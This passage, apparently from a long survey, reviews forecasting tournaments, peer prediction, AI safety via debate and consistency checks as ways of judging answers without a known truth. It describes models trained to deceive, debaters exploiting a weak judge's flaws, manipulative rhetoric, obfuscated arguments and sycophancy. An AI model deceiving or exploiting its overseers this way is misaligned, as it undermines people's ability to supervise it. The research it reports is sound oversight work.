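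But if everyone relies on the same faulty data, all their estimates could be too high by the same amount. People who don't know about the fault will report these inflated estimates, be close to m and collect their prizes. The model excludes this case, in which the method would be most misleading, because it assumes that errors are independent.

### How accurate reciprocal scoring was

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, whose answers would be known by the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, using Brier scoring, which penalises the squared distance between forecast and outcome. The second competed for prizes based on how closely they matched a panel of superforecasters, people who had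 excelled in earlier tournaments. In the third group, the same prizes were awarded by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters also took part, with prizes based on outcomes.

In the table, 0 is the average error of the lottery group, and lower numbers are better. The medians are below 0 because a few very inaccurate people raised the average.

| Basis of prizes | Median error of best estimates | Median error across the full range of estimates |
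|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Match with superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Actual outcomes (superforecasters only) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For participants' best estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring, and both did clearly better than the lottery. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse when participants also had to give a range that probably contained the answer. The result shows that people will work for a prize that depends only on other forecasters. It is weaker evidence that the forecasters on the panel know anything. Participants could look up recent case counts and oil prices, and had good reason to expect superforecasters to be close to the truth about them. For questions about the next century, the organiser has to trust that the panel is good.

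The second study was closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 as things stood, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted various policies. After two weeks, the teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both thought that combining compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives that year.

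The forecasters agreed on how many people would die, the only part of their answers that anyone could check, and they were wrong. Their median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The reported 2020 figure was near their 75th percentile, within the range they had thought plausible. They may still have ranked the policies well, since a forecaster can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still know that masks help more than closing universities. Later research supported their view that banning large gatherings and tracing contacts had done relatively little. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked above every other single policy. Many of the orders in those studies were looser than the one the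 forecasters had considered.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed, departing from the equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly. The average difference, by their estimate, was only 15%, but the forecasters were a small group chosen for their integrity and skill.

Forecasters could also predict each other's opinions of reasoning. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using these predictions to score how insightful an explanation is and how much a question would reveal. This would reward people for knowing what skilled forecasters find insightful, so the scores would be only as good as those forecasters' judgment.

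### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, used reciprocal scoring in a tournament about threats to human survival. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or disease. Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute that participants worked through four stages, refined their forecasts in teams and wrote up the arguments on each side. They could win prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

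For every question about the years after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The reciprocal score depended on the second answer, so it gave participants a reason to understand the other side but, unlike the 2021 version, no direct reason to get their own forecast right.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The widest gap was over AI. AI experts gave the technology a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%.

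The teams' arguments about AI were familiar conceptual ones that no experiment could settle. Sceptics wrote that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by pursuing them. Others answered that such a system might use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has thought of, and would need to succeed only once. Some expected governments to keep AI away from critical systems because of the danger, while others expected them to hand over control because doing so would be much more efficient.

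After months of this, hardly anyone had changed their mind, perhaps partly because of the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought participants' efforts to persuade each other were spread too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to focus on a few points of real disagreement. Another participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime. According to another comment on the same page, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

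In a smaller study, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 participants spend far more time on the subject, perhaps 50 to 100 hours each. Half were worried about AI and put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical half put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their views. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says the two sides came to understand each other's arguments well. Yet they expected the answer to the best of these questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. They were much closer about the next thousand years, with the worried group putting the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

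In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants in the original tournament were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. The temptation to do this grows as the chance of being proved wrong becomes more remote. The people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

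### Whether good scores identify good forecasters

If the two sides won't converge, an organiser might give more weight to participants with better scores. Those who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of every risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

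Hadshar warns against reading much into this. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years. The score may therefore have measured whom people knew. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which favors anyone whose opinion is typical.

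Accuracy on short-term questions is a more independent test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change or that existing trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

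The correlations between short-term accuracy and views about long-term risk were all close to zero, so we can't tell whether 6% or 1% is the better estimate of extinction risk from who did best on the questions about 2024. This is partly because 38 questions are too few to separate forecasters of similar ability, though more will be settled in 2030. The two kinds of question may also call for different skills. Extrapolating a trend is a good way to predict next year's solar capacity, but it can't be used to estimate the risk of human extinction because there is no trend to extrapolate.

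The early results also contain a large shared error. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening so soon, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. The tournament could penalise these forecasts because the outcomes became known. If the organisers had used reciprocal scoring for the Olympiad question, somebody who expected a gold medal in 2025 would have scored better by predicting the other forecasters' mistake than by giving their own view.

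### Scoring reviews and AI models

Peer prediction was designed for short answers such as "yes" or "280,000 deaths". AI language models have made it possible to apply it to prose, because they can estimate how probable a piece of text is. Suppose two referees review the same paper. A language model first estimates the probability of the second review given only the paper's abstract, and then again after reading the first review. The first referee's score is the increase:

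ln P(second review | abstract, first review) − ln P(second review | abstract)

If two referees both notice that an experiment lacks a control group, the first review makes the second much easier to predict. Calling the paper "interesting and well written" adds little to a review's score, because that could be said of almost any paper.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, which Shengwei Xu and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a measure of this kind to rate AI-written reviews. The measure's scores matched human ratings about as well as GPT-4o's did, a leading AI judge at the time. Rewording or lengthening a review without adding content could raise the score GPT-4o gave it, but had much less effect on the new measure. This is an advantage because padding has often improved the ratings of both reviews and intelligence reports.

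The measure gives a referee no credit for noticing something that the others missed. When only one of the two NeurIPS committees spotted an incorrect proof, a review that pointed out the error would not have helped predict the reviews of people who had overlooked it, so its most valuable sentence would not have raised its score.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues apply peer prediction to AI models' answers. They reward a model when its answer helps another model predict what a third will say. After training a model to deceive, they retrained it with this reward and recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the predicting model was tiny. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

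A deceptive model scores poorly under this method because its inventions don't help predict what honest models say. But the method also rewards a mistake as if it were a fact when all the models have learned it from the same books and websites, because the mistake helps predict their answers.

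## Debates decided by a judge who does not know the answer

Debate, unlike peer prediction, gives one side a reason to expose a mistake that others share. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge who knows less than either. The judge picks a winner, and developers train both systems to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy, and people could supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided.

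### How a long dispute shrinks to one claim

In one example, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she concedes, and the judge has to assess only one fact about passports.

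The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything that matters, such as the beaches or the weather in February. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. Irving and colleagues compare this kind of debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on a vast number of possible games, but one game between strong players is still evidence about which opening was better.

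For a stricter example from arithmetic, suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. To defend her total, she has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob challenges that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she divides it | Half that Bob challenges |
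|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge now only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Each round halves the range, so four rounds are enough for 16 numbers and 30 are enough for a billion. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false figure to challenge.

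Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that can do only fairly quick calculations. Alone, the program can answer only easy questions. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as in a sudoku. With two opposed debaters and enough rounds, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes.

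The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judge assesses the final claim correctly. It shows that a weak judge need not be an obstacle in principle, but it does not show that people are good enough judges. The debate must also end in something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden.

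The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" met this condition. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. The dishonest program could reveal misleading pixels but could not alter them. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% when the debaters chose the pixels.

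### Experiments with a hidden text

Debates in ordinary language came later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had AI models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time.

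| Judges | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. The AI judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is encouraging because it suggests that persuasive skill can help a judge reach the right answer when there is an opponent.

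However, the quotations may explain much of the benefit. Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Otherwise, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' data, quotations alone helped judges more than quotations combined with arguments.

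Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions with AI judges, most of which were weaker than the debaters. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Debate beat both consultancy and the judge answering alone on these sets, except with the weakest judge, but judges did even better when they could read the article themselves. In the other six sets, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate again beat consultancy, but it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate on the text-only questions.

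The researchers also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error, often even though the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's case. The other twelve used questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by adopting the reading that suited its answer. This suggests that debate may work poorly for philosophy, since most of the LMCA raters' large disagreements were about what a text meant.

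### Debates about contested facts

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on factual claims about COVID-19, a harder subject than an unfamiliar story because people may already have opinions to defend. The researchers recruited 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The AI models could cite reference sources, and the judges could question the models. Each judge answered "true" or "false" before and after the exchange, and the researchers scored the answers against experts' fact-checks.

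| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate had a clear advantage over consultancy overall, but for sceptics the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Consultancy was most dangerous when the adviser was wrong and the judge had started out right. In those cases, judges abandoned the correct answer about half the time. Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, but less so after debate.

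A larger project had weaker results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on obscure scientific and technological developments. The judges lacked expertise rather than access to a text, and the researchers led about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. When the final question concerned a different aspect of the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

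Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. In other recent work they cite, researchers trained the debaters instead of only prompting them. In one 2026 study, training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

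Debaters can exploit the weaknesses of human judges too. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 369 people who had not read a detective story judged a debate about who was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding or needless jargon, while the evidence stayed almost the same. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. A typical rhetorical trick may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only the manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge.

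Only 30% of the participants correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Being able to answer an opponent therefore doesn't cancel the effect of style, though judges who notice the style may resist it.

Participants were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they used only four stories, and the order never changed within a story. The comparison is therefore between two stories and two others, and one pair may have been harder. Carro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which judges favoured the second speaker.

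### When the last claim is as disputed as the first

All these experiments score the judge against a known answer, which researchers need to tell whether the judge was persuaded by the truth. Khan and colleagues, for example, could measure how persuasive a model was by counting its wins, but they needed an answer key to discover that persuasion raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancy. On a conceptual question with no answer key, they would see a more skilful model and a more convinced judge in both settings, and couldn't tell whether the judge had become more accurate.

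A debate about Chuck shows the difficulty. Alice says utilitarianism is false because it requires the doctor to kill him. Bob replies that in real life people would find out and stop trusting hospitals, so the theory forbids the killing. Alice stipulates that nobody will ever find out. Bob answers that our intuitions come from a world where people do find out, so we should not trust them about this case. Alice says the killing still seems wrong to her after taking this into account. The debate has narrowed as Irving and colleagues intended, but to whether an intuition about a very strange case is trustworthy. Philosophers disagree about that as much as they do about utilitarianism, and the judge has no simple fact like 3 × 5 to check. She may well side with whoever put the point better, or with the view she already held.

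Irving and colleagues grant that someone could believe debate works for telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. One of their worries is that people might hold on to a mistaken moral sentiment whatever arguments they hear. They suggest testing whether longer debates reduce bias on questions where people answering alone tend to be biased. Such a test would need a known bias, which is easier to establish for a logic puzzle than for the ethics of killing one person to save five.

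Competitive debates between people are already judged without an answer key. Tournament organisers usually assign the sides, and teams in different rooms often argue the same motion at the same time. One panel may award the win to the side supporting the motion while another awards it to the opposition. These verdicts don't conflict, because the adjudicators are judging how well the teams argued, not whether the motion is true. Liu and colleagues note that competitive debating uses explicit criteria and scoring rubrics to make verdicts more consistent, and that checklists have reduced variation between courtroom judges. But even if every adjudicator agreed about who had won, this would show only that they shared a standard of good debating.

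Two differences between the AI proposal and a tournament should help. The systems choose which answer to defend, and may both choose the same one, so neither has to defend an answer it rates as false. Refuting one of an opponent's points can also be enough to win, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for leaving any argument unanswered. These rules remove some of the reward for showmanship, but the judge still has to recognise a refutation.

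### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can also fail on questions that do have answers. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that in debates between people about physics problems, the dishonest side found a way to make its errors almost impossible to locate. They call the result an obfuscated argument. It is long and at least one of its steps is false, but neither debater knows which.

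Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that is extremely hard to factor. The honest debater runs a quick test which shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it must be prime. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot say which without factoring the number. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the ranges, nearly every range the honest debater challenges will contain no factor, just as the dishonest debater said.

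In this example, the honest debater could warn the judge that factors are hard to find. Barnes and Christiano think obfuscated arguments in physics are much harder to tell from honest ones, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Suppose an honest argument has 60 steps, and the judge is 99% sure of each one, independently of the others. The chance that they all hold is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. The dishonest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, which is what an honest debater would say about an obfuscated argument.

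Experts are especially vulnerable to this problem because they often know things from long experience that they cannot explain in steps a layperson could check. A physicist, for example, may sense that an approach is going wrong without being able to prove it to the judge.

The theorem about PSPACE avoids the problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the false step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with realistic computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check, so they lose the advantage of following only one line of it.

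A newer method tries to keep that advantage. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues' *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the two sides have different jobs:

1. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how probable it is that each of them is true.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn.
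4. In the last round, the estimate meets a human judgement about a simple claim.

The prover gains points by correctly predicting whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low, and larger errors earn her more. Suppose a dishonest prover makes an argument from 20 smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 95% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks, she cannot tell whether 95% is too high or too low, so on average she gains nothing. The estimator no longer has to find the false claim to reject the whole argument, because he is sure that one of the 20 is false.

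A dishonest estimator can attack a good argument by casting a little doubt on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest prover's success only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε.

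For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If ten chosen at random were wrong, each of the 40 would have a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion would certainly fail, so ρ is 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4. In a chain of 60 steps that must all hold, one wrong step is enough to make the conclusion fail. If that step were chosen at random, each step would have a 1/60 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1 ÷ 1/60 = 60.

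The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem that a July 2026 revision corrects. Under the corrected theorem, an honest estimator can avoid losing to an obfuscated argument with little more computing power than the prover has, as long as each claim breaks into only a few smaller ones. But an honest prover whose only arguments are long, fragile chains will lose. The method stops liars from winning with obfuscated arguments by also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. This is a sensible choice for safety, but it leaves out many of the cases that worried Barnes and Christiano.

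In philosophy, the main obstacle is the last round, because the theorem assumes that the human judgement there is correct. Stability is less of a problem, since a famous argument may be very short. The argument from Chuck has two premises, so its ρ is only 2.

### Using debate without naming a winner

One can defend debate without assuming that the winner is probably right. A judge who hears both sides may still learn which considerations matter and which replies meet which objections, and can then weigh them herself. This fits the view of Cooper and colleagues that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially in context, which a debate provides. Debate may also help people who never agree. In the long forecasting study on AI risk, the two sides came to understand each other's arguments well but barely changed their estimates.

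Researchers could test this defence without knowing the answer to the question debated. They could have one group read a debate about utilitarianism and another read a one-sided essay of the same length, then compare how well each group picks out the objections that experts on both sides consider serious. If the debate group did better, that would show that debate had informed the judges as well as swaying them, though it would not show who is right about utilitarianism.

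The debates would have to differ from the ones Irving and colleagues propose, which stay short by following one line of argument and ignoring the rest. That works when one fact about passports can settle the question. Someone deciding whether to accept utilitarianism has to weigh Chuck against the theory's attractions and the faults of its rivals, and a debate about the single most contested point would leave most of this out. Irving and colleagues see a similar problem with arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. Debaters would also need to be free to concede good points, which a contest with one winner discourages.

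It is less clear how to train AI systems for such debates, because training requires a reward, and the reward for winning was supposed to make the original debaters honest. Developers could instead reward each debater for raising objections that experts rate highly, using ratings like those in LMCA. But then the ratings would distinguish good arguments from bad ones, and the debate would only produce arguments to rate.

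## Answers tested for consistency with one another

A debate about Chuck can end with the two sides holding different intuitions and the judge unable to tell who is right. The judge can still ask one side a few related questions and check whether the answers contradict each other. If they do, at least one answer is wrong, and the judge can discover this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true.

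The simplest contradictions are between probabilities. Suppose Carol thinks there is a 30% chance that insects are conscious (A), and a 40% chance that insects are conscious and farming them is wrong (A and B). The second claim can't be more likely than the first, because it can only be true if the first is. To measure how large the contradiction is, suppose Carol will buy or sell bets at prices matching her probabilities, and each bet pays $1 if its claim is true. A trader buys the bet on A from her for $0.30 and sells her the bet on "A and B" for $0.40, so he starts $0.10 ahead.

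| What is true | Carol pays him | He pays Carol | His total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| A but not B | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| Not A | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

The trader gains at least $0.10 whatever the truth is, without knowing anything about insects. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a person's probabilities for a finite set of events are open to a Dutch book if and only if they break the rules of probability. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on this theorem.

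Carol could refuse to bet, and nobody will ever settle a bet on the ethics of insect farming, so the imaginary trader is useful mainly for measuring incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar score it as the largest profit he could guarantee for each dollar staked. Here he would stake $0.50 on each bet and make $0.05. This matches the five points by which Carol could move each probability, to 35%, to make them consistent.

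Preferences can also be inconsistent. Suppose the director of a charity prefers funding eye surgery to funding schools, schools to malaria nets, and malaria nets to eye surgery. She has a grant for nets and will pay $1 for any switch she prefers. She switches to schools, then to eye surgery, then back to nets, and has lost $3. This argument is less secure than the one about probabilities, because a few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, think the relation "better than" can itself be circular.

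### Contradictions on conceptual questions

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies such checks to AI models. Cooper and colleagues ask separate copies of a model for probabilities or preference orderings on conceptual issues, then check whether the answers are consistent. They used AI models to write nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types and filtered them automatically. They then checked and approved 567 themselves, and only those count towards the index.

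People need to check the constraints because a faulty one would penalise a model for being right. Oesterheld takes an example from Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the open one. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about what you will get, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Anyone who accepts that the theory recommends this should be at least as confident that taking one box is right as they are that the theory is right. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem can still accept that constraint. Oesterheld thinks people can often agree on constraints for conceptual questions even when they disagree about the answers, which makes consistency a promising way to score models.

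A score of 100 on ACCoRD means perfect consistency. In August 2026 even the best models scored well below that, and Cooper and colleagues were very unsure when models would reach it. The researchers think that if a model contradicts itself on a set of questions, people should not trust its reasoning about them by default.

Comparing answers can also expose faults that are invisible in any single answer. *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency* (2026) gives the example of sycophancy, where a model adapts its answers to the user's opinions. A model might give a utilitarian a good argument for killing Chuck and give a critic of utilitarianism a good argument for sparing him. Either argument would look fine to someone who saw only that one.

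### Finding the wrong answer

A contradiction between two answers shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, illustrate this with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. People can't reliably judge its assessment of a position, but even a novice can see that rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. The researchers rotated and reflected 200,000 such positions. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), Leela's assessments of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases.

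The same method works on bail decisions, where experts may disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases the model refused bail but would have granted it to someone with a worse record. At least one of the two decisions in each case was wrong, but the check doesn't show whether the model was too harsh or too lenient.

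Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, show why contradictions are hard to repair. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong.

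The researchers compared several ways to repair inconsistent forecasts, using GPT-5.1's answers to 1,587 questions. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set reduced their error by 2.8%. Using an AI model with no special training to reconcile them also removed every contradiction, but increased the error by 4%. The best method trained a small model to read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers. It removed most of the inconsistency and reduced the error by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% when the researchers left out the reasoning.

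This suggests resolving a contradiction by looking at the reasons for each answer. However, Yuan and colleagues trained their model partly on the outcomes of past events, so it could learn which kinds of reasoning tended to be right. A model can't be trained that way on arguments about insect consciousness, because there are no known outcomes to learn from.

People also rely on explanations when they resolve contradictions. Across the three studies in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), participants tended to look for an explanation of the conflict and then gave up more beliefs than they needed to. This can be sensible, because someone who catches a friend in one lie has reason to doubt the friend's other claims, even if those contain no contradiction.

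### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

Forecasts eventually prove right or wrong, so researchers can test whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight AI models. They used one set of questions from forecasting websites and another they generated from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means forecasters with fewer contradictions were more accurate.

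| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Overall consistency was a fairly good guide to accuracy, but some individual checks were useless. Part of the relationship is probably due to general ability, since better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasting error with the models' error on a test of college-level knowledge and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The consistency checks therefore predicted accuracy only slightly better than the knowledge test did.

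Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship in fifteen newer models, which estimated the chance that a share's next-day return would fall within various ranges. The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could have affected their accuracy scores. The researchers also applied their measure to share returns ten years ahead, which nobody can check yet.

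Their other experiments suggest that a model can become more coherent without learning anything about the subject. When they put all fourteen questions about a share to the model GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared, presumably because the model could now make its numbers add up. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", made its separate answers less coherent.

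Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the adjustment targeted, but not reliably on other checks, and accuracy did not reliably improve. Improving accuracy may have a stronger effect on consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which researchers trained a model on the outcomes of events. The model's forecasts came to contradict each other less, although the training did not aim for consistency.

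### Bland and dogmatic answers

A forecaster can avoid some contradictions by giving uninformative answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question will pass several of their checks. For example, 50% for an event and 50% for its opposite add up to 100%. But a forecaster who does this fails the first check in the table, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and the forecast for "A and B" is 0.5. That may partly explain why this check predicted accuracy so well. The forecaster fails only three of the ten checks, and on the news questions these three had the highest correlations with accuracy (0.63 to 0.75). On the website questions, though, one of the three had a correlation of only 0.20.

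Dogmatic answers pass consistency checks at least as easily. Andrews and Sarkar note that someone certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Even the most thorough consistency check would find no fault in that person's probabilities.

Oesterheld ran a small experiment to test whether consistent judges are better at assessing philosophical arguments. He made 398 slightly reworded versions of critiques from LMCA, the dataset of expert-rated objections, and measured how much AI judges' scores changed with the wording. A judge who gave every critique 0.3 would look perfectly consistent, so he divided the change in each judge's scores by how much they varied across the whole dataset. He concedes that this correction favours judges who give many 0s and 1s.

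| What varied | Number of judges | Correlation between inconsistency and error on LMCA |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | 32 | 0.38 |
| Instructions and settings for GPT-5 nano | 116 | 0.24 |
| Instructions and settings for Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 |

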